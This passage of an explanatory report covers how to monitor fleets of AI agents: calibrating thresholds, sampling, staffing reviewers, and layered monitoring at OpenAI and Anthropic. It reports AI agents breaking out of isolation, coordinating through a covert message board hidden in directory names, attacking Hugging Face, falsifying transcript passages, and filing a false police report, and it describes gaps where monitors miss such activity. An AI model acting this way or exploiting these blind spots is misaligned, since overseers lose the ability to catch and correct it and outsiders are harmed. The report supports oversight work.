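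Calibrating a threshold takes more clean examples than one might expect. The simplest safe method is to collect examples of acceptable work, score them, and set the threshold at the highest score among them. With 59 independent examples, the owner can then be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent. If the true rate were higher, the chance that all 59 stayed at or below the threshold would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The general rule is

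m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where m is the number of examples, α the highest acceptable false alarm rate and δ the permitted chance of being wrong. For the rate of 0.01 percent that would make about half the alarms real in the running example, m comes to 29,956. The examples must also resemble the work that the validator will see later, and the calculation gives no assurance about recall. In another of Gao's tests there were only 23 independent clean examples, too few to certify even a 10 percent rate, so the method set no threshold at all.

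False alarms also add up over repeated checks, which is a serious problem if a single alarm stops an agent's whole task. If the validator checks ten actions in one task and has a 5 percent false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1 percent, provided the errors are independent. In the running example, each agent takes 60 actions an hour, so even with a 1 percent rate, about 45 percent of well-behaved agents would trigger an alarm in any given hour.

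False alarms tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor for agents that another party recruits to leak information. If the monitor's errors had been independent and occurred at the nominal 5 percent rate, about 69 percent of episodes would have had at least one flag, but only 59 percent did. About 24 percent of the actions it flagged were real leaks. An owner who wants to limit how many tasks the validator interrupts should therefore set the threshold using the measured rate of false alarms per task.

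A single threshold also assumes that a score means the same thing for every kind of work. The validator might give an unusual supplier order and an unusual customer email the same score of 7 out of 10, even though the order is far more likely to be a real problem. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) examined this assumption on programming and mathematics problems with three families of models, and found that dividing cases into groups and allocating checks to each group separately helped only when scores were not comparable across groups. A company with several kinds of agent should test whether scores are comparable before it decides between one ranked list and separate thresholds.

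### What a random sample can find

A company that can't check everything may check a random sample. If reviewers examine each action with probability s, they miss any particular unacceptable action with probability 1 − s. They miss all of k such actions with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so their chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

At a sampling rate of 5 percent, the agents must commit 59 unacceptable actions before the chance of catching at least one reaches 95 percent. (The calibration rule uses the same calculation, so it also gives 59.) At a rate of 0.2 percent, they must commit 1,497. If they commit six an hour, that takes about ten hours at the higher rate and more than ten days at the lower one. If reviewers recognise only 90 percent of the unacceptable actions they see, the effective sampling rate falls from 5 to 4.5 percent, and the number of actions needed rises from 59 to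 66.

This delay may be acceptable for frequent faults. If the shop's stock agent puts the wrong delivery date on one order in 50, a sample of 300 orders will contain about six errors, enough to reveal the problem and roughly how common it is. Unlike a suspicion score, random sampling also prevents agents from predicting which actions will be checked, and it may uncover kinds of fault that nobody had thought to look for.

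Sampling is a poor safeguard against rare, severe actions. An agent can delete the company's only customer database just once, and a 5 percent sample misses that action 95 percent of the time. A clean sample is also weak evidence of safety. If reviewers find nothing wrong in n actions, they can be 95 percent confident only that the base rate of unacceptable actions is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean actions, the rate could still be nearly one in 1,000, or almost 60 an hour. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean actions, or 2,500 hours of review.

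Election auditors make a similar calculation. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* (Aslam, Popa and Rivest, 2007) gives a simple upper limit on the sample needed to detect, with a chosen probability, whether a set of objects contains b or more bad ones. In an election, b can be the number of corrupted precincts that would change the winner, so a close race needs a larger sample than a landslide. With agents, a single bad action may do serious damage, so b is one. Reviewers must then examine 95 percent of a batch to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single bad action in it.

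Owners can find more unacceptable actions with the same number of checks if they check the riskier kinds of action more often. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for sampling in financial audits, one sample is more efficient than another if it achieves the same objectives with fewer items. Suppose payments and deletions make up 5 percent of the actions in the running example but half of the unacceptable ones. A random sample of 120 actions an hour finds an unacceptable one about every 83 hours. If reviewers spend all 120 checks on payments and deletions, they find one about every eight hours. But they would never find any of the other half, so it makes sense to keep some checks for a random sample of everything else.

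### When agreement needs checking more than disagreement

When several agents answer the same question, the owner can also use the split in their votes to decide which answers to check. A 5–4 vote seems to need a check more than a 9–0 vote does. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this is wrong.

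In a model by Krishnamaneni and Kurni, nine workers vote yes or no on a question such as whether an invoice is genuine. In ordinary cases, each worker errs 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. In 10 percent of cases, a shared failure, such as all nine reading the same false document, makes each worker err 80 or 90 percent of the time. A verifier can replace the majority's verdict with its own, which is wrong 2 percent of the time in both kinds of case. The researchers compared three ways to use the same number of checks: on close votes (5–4 and 6–3), on random cases, or on whichever vote splits offer the largest expected reduction in error.

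| Worker error in a shared failure | Cases checked | Error with no checks | Close votes checked | Random cases checked | Ranked by expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes is the best of these policies when the workers err 80 percent of the time in a shared failure, but it is worse than choosing at random when they err 90 percent of the time. Using the model's formulas to calculate how often the majority is wrong for each vote split shows why.

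| Vote split | Majority wrong, 80% case | Majority wrong, 90% case |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In an example with 1,000 cases, 900 are ordinary and 100 are shared failures. Workers err independently in the ordinary cases, so all nine are right about 121 times and almost never all wrong. A wrong unanimous vote therefore almost always comes from a shared failure. In the shared failures, all nine are wrong about 13 times if each errs 80 percent of the time, but about 39 times if each errs 90 percent of the time. At 90 percent, 39 of the 160 unanimous votes are wrong, and the best policy checks all the 9–0 votes first, then the 5–4 votes. It uses almost no checks on the 6–3 votes, which take up more than two-thirds of the checks under the close-vote rule.

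The verifier may share the failure (a later section covers why agents and their checkers make the same mistakes). In the 80 percent case, with a verifier that is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every vote gives 11.80 percent error, slightly worse than checking none. Of the cutoffs Krishnamaneni and Kurni tried, checking only the 5–4 votes worked best, with 10.39 percent error. With no shared failures and a good verifier, the same cutoff reduces error from 1.96 to 0.47 percent. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) studies a harder problem, where the owner can't see when a tool has become unreliable and one of the checks may depend on that tool. Its results also come from simulation, without language models.

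The way votes reach the validator also affects the verdict. If three team leads each collect three votes, they can pass on either the number of yes votes or only their team's majority. If two teams have two yes votes each and the third has none, two of the three teams favour yes, but only four of the nine workers do. Passing on only the majorities changes the verdict for 54 of the 512 possible combinations of votes. With shared failures at 80 percent, this raises error from 11.57 to 12.42 percent, and without shared failures from 1.96 to 3.02 percent. Passing on the counts gives the same verdicts as sending all nine votes to the validator, but takes three messages instead of nine. It takes only three more bits in total than passing on majorities, and it preserves the vote split that the checking rule needs. If all three teams vote two to one for yes, the majorities look unanimous even though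 the actual vote is 6–3.

All of these votes are synthetic, and the study is a preprint. Real agents differ in skill, influence one another in ways that a single shared failure doesn't capture, and often produce answers more complicated than a yes or no. The ranked policy also has an unfair advantage in the model because it uses the true error rates, which an owner would have to estimate. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest checking trusted cases at every vote split to measure how often the majority and the verifier are wrong. The result is still a good reason to include some unanimous verdicts in any review.

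### Adjusting caution after each mistake

An owner who doesn't know the error rates can instead start with a guess and correct it as mistakes come to light. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, ICML 2026) presents one such method, Calibrated Collective Oversight. It combines several weak checkers, called overseers, to choose among the actions an agent proposes.

Suppose the shop's stock agent proposes an order for 500 kettles from a new supplier and an order for 100 from the usual one. The method always adds a cautious baseline action, here to order nothing and ask the owner. The agent scores the three options 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 for usefulness. Three overseers then score every option by their own criteria, such as price or the supplier's record. The penalty for an action a is the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline a₀:

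Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |qₙ(a) − qₙ(a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. Suppose all three overseers give the baseline 0.9. If they give the large order 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, its penalty is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. If they give the small order 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, its penalty is 0.2. The method picks the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ·Δ(a), where U is usefulness and λ (lambda) is the level of caution. With λ at zero, the agent gets its large order. Above about 0.29 the small order wins, and from 2 upwards the method orders nothing. The penalty counts differences in both directions, so an action that the overseers rate much higher than the baseline also incurs one.

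After each action, the method observes the harm ℓ, which runs from 0 for none to 1, and updates its caution:

λ(next) = λ + η·(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the owner will tolerate and η sets the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, which matches the tolerated rate of one in 20, or 5 percent.

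Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average harm is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is the level at which the method always chooses the baseline. If the kettle decision were typical, with λ̄ = 2 and λ₀ = 0, the extra term would be 7.7 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.8 points after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

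It also holds when the overseers judge actions poorly, but the method is then less useful. If overseers can barely tell a harmful action from the baseline, λ has to be very high before the penalty outweighs the agent's preference, and at that level the method also rejects many good actions. The proof requires that the baseline never does harm, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the baseline, and that someone observes the harm after each action.

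The last of these requirements seems the hardest to meet, because an owner who could reliably see the harm in every action would already have solved much of the monitoring problem. Random errors in the observations average out, but systematic ones don't. If the owner notices only half of the harmful actions, the method can settle at a true harm rate of 10 percent while reporting 5 percent. Delay does less damage, because the bound grows by only D/T if reports of harm arrive up to D rounds late. Harmful actions may still come in bursts before the caution rises in response.

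In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three candidate fixes for each of 300 real software problems. For the most thorough fix, the agent had a 50 percent chance of receiving a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. The most basic fix never contained a deliberate flaw and served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

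| Policy | Fixes used that carried a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method closely matched its targets. But at the 5 percent target, it solved only about seven more problems out of 300 than always using the baseline, and less than half as many as the agent without oversight. The thorough fix was free of planted flaws in almost half the cases, so better overseers could have kept much more of its value. The method had the same weakness in a simpler version of the experiment, where 30 percent of the most thorough fixes were sabotaged. At the 5 percent target, it fell back on the baseline 66 percent of the time.

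Overman and Bayati also compared the method with a majority vote of the overseers, refitting the vote's acceptance threshold to the whole history after every case. This made the vote slow to adapt. When the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 percent, the vote let through 18.2 percent flawed fixes against a target of 5 percent, while the new method let through 6.1 percent. The new method was less precise with fewer overseers but still worked. With agents and overseers from the GPT-5.4 family, it let through 7.1 percent with one overseer and 4.7 percent with ten, at the same 5 percent target.

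In a second test, on text-based adventure games that involve moral choices, the loss of reward was smaller. In one game, the method reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent at a target of 15 percent, with no loss of reward. At a target of 5 percent, violations were 6.2 percent and the reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5, close to the 35.0 of an agent that always took the safest option. Each run lasted only 100 steps, which may be too short for the extra term in the bound to become small.

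These tests suited the method because harm was common and the controller received feedback immediately. In the running example, unacceptable actions occur once in 10,000, so a target of 5 percent, which allows 3,000 unacceptable actions an hour, would never make the agents more cautious. A target of one in 10,000 is possible in principle, but the controller would receive feedback on only about six events an hour, even if somebody noticed them all. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average does not suit extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend checks on individual actions for those. The method fits best where mistakes are frequent, minor and easy to recognise afterwards, such as refunds that the shop later finds it should have refused.

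## Working out how much one validator and its reviewers can handle

Whatever threshold the owner picks, the validator needs computing power to reach its verdicts, and reviewers need time to investigate its alarms. A company can often rent more computing power the same day, but hiring and training reviewers takes far longer, so reviewer time is usually the tighter limit.

### How many copies of the validator to run

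Suppose the validator in the running example takes six seconds to judge an action. At 60,000 actions an hour, that is 360,000 seconds of work every hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the company needs 100 copies of the validator running without pause. The copies all use the same model and rules, so they are still one shared validator. With 125 copies, each would be busy 80 percent of the time.

The 25 extra copies let the company catch up after a breakdown. A ten-minute breakdown leaves 10,000 actions waiting. The 125 copies can judge 75,000 actions an hour, 15,000 more than arrive, so they clear the backlog in 40 minutes. With exactly 100 copies, the company would never catch up, because those copies can judge only as many actions an hour as arrive.

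An undersized gate fails differently from an undersized monitor. With only 50 copies, a monitor falls another 30,000 actions behind every hour, and after eight hours each new action waits eight hours for its verdict. If every agent instead stops until the gate has checked its latest action, the agents slow to 30 actions an hour, half their normal pace, and the queue can't grow beyond 1,000 actions, one per agent. People will soon complain about a slow gate, but an overloaded monitor may go unnoticed because the agents keep working as usual.

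The six seconds also depend on how much the validator reads. Suppose each action adds 1,000 words to an agent's transcript. A validator that rereads the hour's transcript so far after each action reads 1,000 words, then 2,000, and eventually 60,000, for a total of 1.83 million words. If it reads the transcript only after every 30th action, the total is 90,000 words, but a bad action can go unchecked for half an hour. Software can reuse some of the computation from earlier readings, which reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it.

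### What a second filter saves

The validator raises about 605 alarms an hour, nearly all of them false. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 50 hours of work every hour, so the company needs some 50 reviewers on duty, or 63 if each is busy 80 percent of the time. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. Overseeing 1,000 agents therefore takes about 265 employees to fill the 63 posts.

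The obvious remedy is to put a slower, more careful filter between the validator and the human reviewers. Suppose it takes two minutes per alarm and passes on 95 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones.

| Stage | Cases per hour | Time per case | Needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 60,000 | 6 seconds | 100 copies |
| Second filter | 605 | 2 minutes | About 20 copies |
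| Human reviewers | 35 | 5 minutes | About 3 people |

Running the second filter on every action would take 2,000 copies. Placed behind the first validator, it needs only about 20 and cuts the number of reviewers from 50 to about three. The share of alarms that are real rises from 0.9 percent to about 15 percent, but overall recall falls from 90 percent to 85.5 percent (0.90 × 0.95).

Whether the filter is worth using depends on what a missed action costs. At the earlier figures of $5 of reviewer time per alarm and $5,000 saved per unacceptable action stopped, the filter saves about $2,850 of review an hour but discards 0.27 true alarms an hour, which costs $1,350. It therefore saves money overall if its 20 copies cost less than $1,500 an hour to run. If stopping an action saved more than about $10,500, it would be cheaper to have people review every alarm, provided they could still pick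 out the real ones.

These estimates assume that the two stages err independently. If they don't, the staffing estimate is affected most. Suppose someone measured the filter's 95 and 5 percent rates on ordinary traffic rather than on cases the validator had already flagged. Overall recall would still be between 85 and 90 percent, but anywhere from none to all 600 of the false alarms could reach people. The filter may flag a harmless action for the same reason the validator did, and if this happened every time, the company would again need 50 reviewers. The owner should therefore test the filter on alarms the validator has actually raised.

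In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that analysts in corporate security centres face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71 percent suffer burnout. They also point out that some alerts require expertise. For example, someone reviewing a bank's agents may have to decide whether a client was rejected for defensible reasons or because of discrimination, which may take more than five minutes.

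### Why queues lengthen sharply near full load

Three reviewers can together handle 36 alarms an hour, which is just enough for 35. In practice they would be far behind much of the time.

Take a single reviewer first. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of t, the average time from alarm to finished review is

t / (1 − u),

where u is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the alarms take up.

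| Load | Average time for a 5-minute review, including the wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 100 minutes |
| 99% | 500 minutes |

The reason is that a reviewer can't save up idle time. If three extra alarms arrive together after a quiet half hour, the reviewer still has 15 minutes of additional work. At 80 percent load they have 12 spare minutes an hour and catch up in an hour and a quarter. At 95 percent they have three spare minutes an hour, so catching up takes five hours, and another burst will probably come before then. More uniform review times help. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time from alarm to finished review would be 15 minutes at 80 percent load and about 53 at 95 percent.

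For several reviewers who share a queue, the standard formula gives an average response time of about 70 minutes with three reviewers and about seven minutes with four. Adding the fourth reviewer raises the cost of reviewing by a third and makes the response ten times as fast. If each of the four had a separate queue, the average would be about 19 minutes, because one reviewer could sit idle while alarms waited for another. Pooling the review work therefore helps whatever the owner decides about the validator itself.

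Large pools of validator copies can also run closer to full load. With 125 copies, only about one action in 100 would have to wait, and even with 110 the average wait would be well under a second.

These formulas assume that alarms are independent, which is doubtful when the agents share tools and exchange messages. Suppose a supplier's website fails and 300 agents try the same forbidden workaround within a minute. The four reviewers can handle 48 alarms an hour, and ordinary alarms take up 35 of those, so clearing the extra 300 would take about 23 hours. An owner can avoid most of that delay by grouping alarms with a common cause, so that people review one incident instead of 300, and by putting the most serious alarms first.

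### How many agents one person can steer

Reviewers see an agent only when the validator flags it. People who also steer agents, by answering their questions and correcting their course, face another limit. Robotics researchers call it fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep working effectively. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two durations:

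FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator spends on a robot at each turn, and neglect time (NT) is how long the robot then works acceptably on its own. If an agent needs five minutes of attention after every 45 minutes of independent work, one person can steer 45/5 + 1 = 10 agents, and the company needs 100 people for its 1,000 agents. For one person to steer all 1,000, each agent would have to work acceptably on its own for 83 hours between five-minute periods of attention.

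In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured neglect time by giving operators a second task and tracking how the robot performed in the meantime.

The simple formula overestimates capacity because it assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that uncrewed aircraft spend waiting. In their simulations this lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation and didn't notice that an aircraft needed them. Capacity still fell by 36 percent when the aircraft ran themselves and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, which is closer to how people supervise AI agents. A rough correction is to add the wait to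 the interaction time. If each agent in the example waits ten minutes for attention, fan-out drops from ten to 45/15 + 1 = 4.

The estimate is better suited to steering than to catching misconduct. It assumes that the robots are independent and alike, and that a neglected robot mostly wastes time. But an agent can delete a database in the first minute of a 45-minute neglect time, even if it was doing well by every measure of productivity until then.

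### How OpenAI layers its checks

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a real system of this kind. It has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human responders. The early layers check a lot of traffic using little computing power, while the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activations. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI designed them to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms. OpenAI also forwards a random 5 percent of the traffic that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a report in Spanish, the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

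In the running example, suppose the probes in such a layer flag 95 percent of unacceptable actions and 10 percent of acceptable ones (both rates are invented). The six-second validator would then receive about 8,700 actions an hour, including the random 5 percent of the actions they don't flag, and would need about 15 copies instead of 100. The random sample adds almost nothing to recall, but it helps reveal what the probes miss. It does so slowly, because the validator would find such a miss only about once every three days.

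In Layer 1, a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. When OpenAI trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, or its employees use its coding agent Codex, this check runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checking this activity at least every 30 minutes.

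A flagged case goes to Layer 2, an investigating agent that can read the flagged agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security, where someone may have to intervene, and for alignment, where the behaviour may be worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. The alignment side also compares reports to find recurring patterns, which would help when 300 alarms share one cause.

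Not all of OpenAI's internal traffic passes through every layer:

| Internal traffic | Probes first? | Comparison with outside logs? | When an alert can page a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the most capable models | No | Yes | At any hour |
| Employees' use of Codex | No | Yes | Paging switched off |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Office hours |
| Less sensitive work | Yes | No | Office hours |

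NDTV Profit says the probes were skipped because of their sensitivity. The Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly when traffic isn't compared with outside logs.

When paging is on, a high-priority security alert typically reaches staff within 15 minutes. In September, a model in training found a way to the live internet. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. An agent that acts once a minute would have taken up to 18 more actions by then.

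The last column of the table depends on staffing decisions. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all its traffic. If people are paged only during office hours, an alert late on Friday afternoon may wait 64 hours, during which an agent in the running example would take 3,840 actions. Some critical alerts already pause the affected work automatically. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit the damage when no reviewer responds, but it would also cause some needless interruptions.

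For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every training run of this kind, every evaluation and every environment with tool use. It also monitors most work by models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments with tools. The company did not publish detection rates with its October description, so outsiders can't determine from the coverage figures how much misconduct goes undetected.

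### What outside customers get

OpenAI also runs a version of the system on customers' use, with tools, of models above the critical cybersecurity level in its safety policy. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review cases flagged by this version. The system can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

The response to a flag depends on how the customer's software connects to the model, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*. If the software uses the newer Responses interface in a way that lets OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation, the system can block further steps. If the software uses Responses but OpenAI can't recognise the conversation, the customer can receive alerts, but the conversation continues. Requests through the older Chat Completions interface get no misalignment monitoring,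 although other safety checks still apply.

The system monitors agents rather than approving their actions in advance, and stopping a conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. An alert contains no transcript and gives at most a category of concern. For customers who forbid OpenAI to retain their data, it may give no reason at all. OpenAI advises customers to keep their own records, compare the agent's actions with the intended work, and keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

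If the kitchen shop ran its agents on such a model, its owner would therefore be the human layer. OpenAI would pay for the automated screening, at least initially, but the owner would still need someone to investigate each alert. The number of alerts would depend on a threshold that OpenAI sets.

### How Anthropic reviews work afterwards

Anthropic runs its online gate and also reads transcripts after the agents have acted. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats this asynchronous monitoring separately from measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes and classifiers.

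The share of output that after-the-fact monitors read varies widely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 reads all extended-reasoning outputs from common agent software. Anthropic samples only 0.2 percent of some other traffic, according to a comparison of three companies by Diario TI (2026). That traffic included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into real systems without permission. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use happens where it has monitoring, but it gives no percentages.

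Assuming that Anthropic draws records independently, a 0.2 percent sample has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one telltale record if an incident leaves 50 of them. With 500, the chance is 63 percent. Even if the sample includes one, a single record from a long attack may look harmless by itself.

These figures are as of mid-July. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal agent use of its frontier models.

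Human review has been slow. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own document. Diario TI's summary of it mentions human review that lagged by days. In one case, a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. OpenAI's 15 minutes is not directly comparable with a lag of days, because it measures how soon a high-priority alert reaches someone, not how soon people work through less urgent cases. But for an agent that takes 1,440 actions a day, review after several days can only help to explain what happened and prevent a repeat.

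Google DeepMind has proposed judging a monitoring system by its coverage, its ability to detect misconduct and its response time. The company's prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks after they had run. Most of the flagged cases were misunderstandings or overeagerness, with no sign of hostile intent. Such cases still take up reviewers' time, and some do as much damage as a deliberate attack.

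### What real-time checking costs

Checking every query with a second, equally capable language model can double the cost of running the system, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Activation probes add almost nothing to the cost, because they use numbers the model has already computed.

Most of the saving comes from combining the two kinds of check. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers examine a model's replies in real time for violations of the company's usage policies. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the extra computing these classifiers need from 23 percent to about 1 percent by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share it flags. If the heavier analysis still added 23 percent for each exchange it examined, and the light check added nothing, a total of 1 percent would mean that about one exchange in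 23 gets the heavier analysis.

But an owner of agents shouldn't budget for 1 percent. These classifiers look for misuse in a model's replies, while an agent's transcript can run for hours, and an action may look harmless unless the checker also reads what led up to it. A random sample also adds to the bill, because traffic that skips the probes incurs the full cost of review. If a reviewing model costs as much to run as the agent, sending it 5 percent of the unflagged traffic adds up to 5 percent to the bill, on top of the cost of reviewing whatever the probes flag.

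Storage is another limit. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to keep every reasoning step, tool call and message between agents, and they recommend heavier monitoring for the agents that can do the most harm. They find that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets rather than on risk.

The validator can spend longer on risky actions without spending more time overall. In the running example, payments and deletions make up 5 percent of the actions, or 3,000 an hour. If the company gave each of those a full minute and each of the other 57,000 actions three seconds, it would need about 98 copies of the validator. That is slightly fewer than it would need to give every action six seconds, and the riskiest actions would get ten times as long. The kettle orders would get the full minute and the price cuts three seconds, but the validator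 would probably still approve them all.

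## Checking what the agents do together

The validator approves the kettle orders because it never reads them next to the price cuts. In a shop with three agents this is easy to fix, since one reader can read all three transcripts together. But the 1,000 agents in the running example form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far more than any validator can compare.

Checking transcripts in random batches barely helps. Suppose the validator can read 50 transcripts together, and every hour the company sorts the 1,000 transcripts at random into 20 batches of 50. If a harm shows only when five particular transcripts are read together, all five must be in the same batch for the validator to catch it. Once the first is placed, the other four must fall into the remaining 49 places in its batch. The chance of that is 49/999 × 48/998 × 47/997 × 46/996, or about five in a million.

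| Transcripts needed | Chance that one batch holds them all | Average wait with hourly sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 20 hours |
| 3 | 0.24% | 18 days |
| 5 | 0.0005% | 22 years |

Batches therefore have to group the transcripts of linked agents. Two agents are linked if one started the other, sent it a message or wrote a file that it read. If each of the 1,000 agents is linked to ten others, there are only 5,000 linked pairs, and a batch covering one agent and those linked to it has 11 transcripts. Agents can also be linked without exchanging messages, as the shop's pricing and stock agents are, because both read and change the same stock figures.

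Following links doesn't narrow down what the validator has to check when all 1,000 agents use the same service, because that service links them all. The method also misses any link that nobody recorded. OpenAI ran into both problems in July 2026.

### What overseers could see of the Hugging Face incident

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

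The board was hard to see because it was inside an ordinary service. The agents installed software through a package repository called Artifactory, which did not keep its users' activity separate, and they left messages there in the names of directories. A record of which agent had started which would have shown no connection between them. Linking every agent that used the repository would have included a great many that had only installed software. The useful sign was that one agent created a directory and another, with a different task, read it.

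People at OpenAI had seen parts of this weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a note for others on May 12. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On July 4 heavy agent activity brought the repository down. The security team that responded removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the repository, which happened to wipe the board. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. The cybersecurity tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board. On July 19 an alert about unusual credential use led to an investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. One team had seen the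 messages and another had handled the outage, so the human overseers had the same problem as a validator that reads one transcript at a time.

Some single transcripts did contain warning signs, though. When one agent found the board, its reasoning included the words "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others noted that attacking an outside company was probably beyond their task. A validator that read any one of these transcripts could have raised an alarm without comparing it with another. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and it later investigated the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations, among other issues. The incident is therefore evidence about safeguard coverage at least as much as about group-level failure.

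A modest random sample of transcripts might have been enough to find an agent using the board. METR puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands. If it was 24,000, the board's users made up 5 percent, and a sample of 59 complete transcripts would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. On the first evening, when just over 50 agents had found the board, the chance would have been only about 12 percent. OpenAI could have improved those odds by checking agents that were stuck. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

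No single transcript could show how the agents were organised. One agent acted as a coordinator, and METR estimates that while active it sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. Out of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to the coordinator, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. Each of those nine transcripts would contain a request from another agent, with no indication of how many others had received one.

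Reconstructing all this afterwards was hard too. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that an agent had falsified, all on a small scale. The earlier figure of one in five is for attempts. OpenAI set the scope, mostly the week from July 7 to 13, and could redact information that wasn't public. The investigators say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text.

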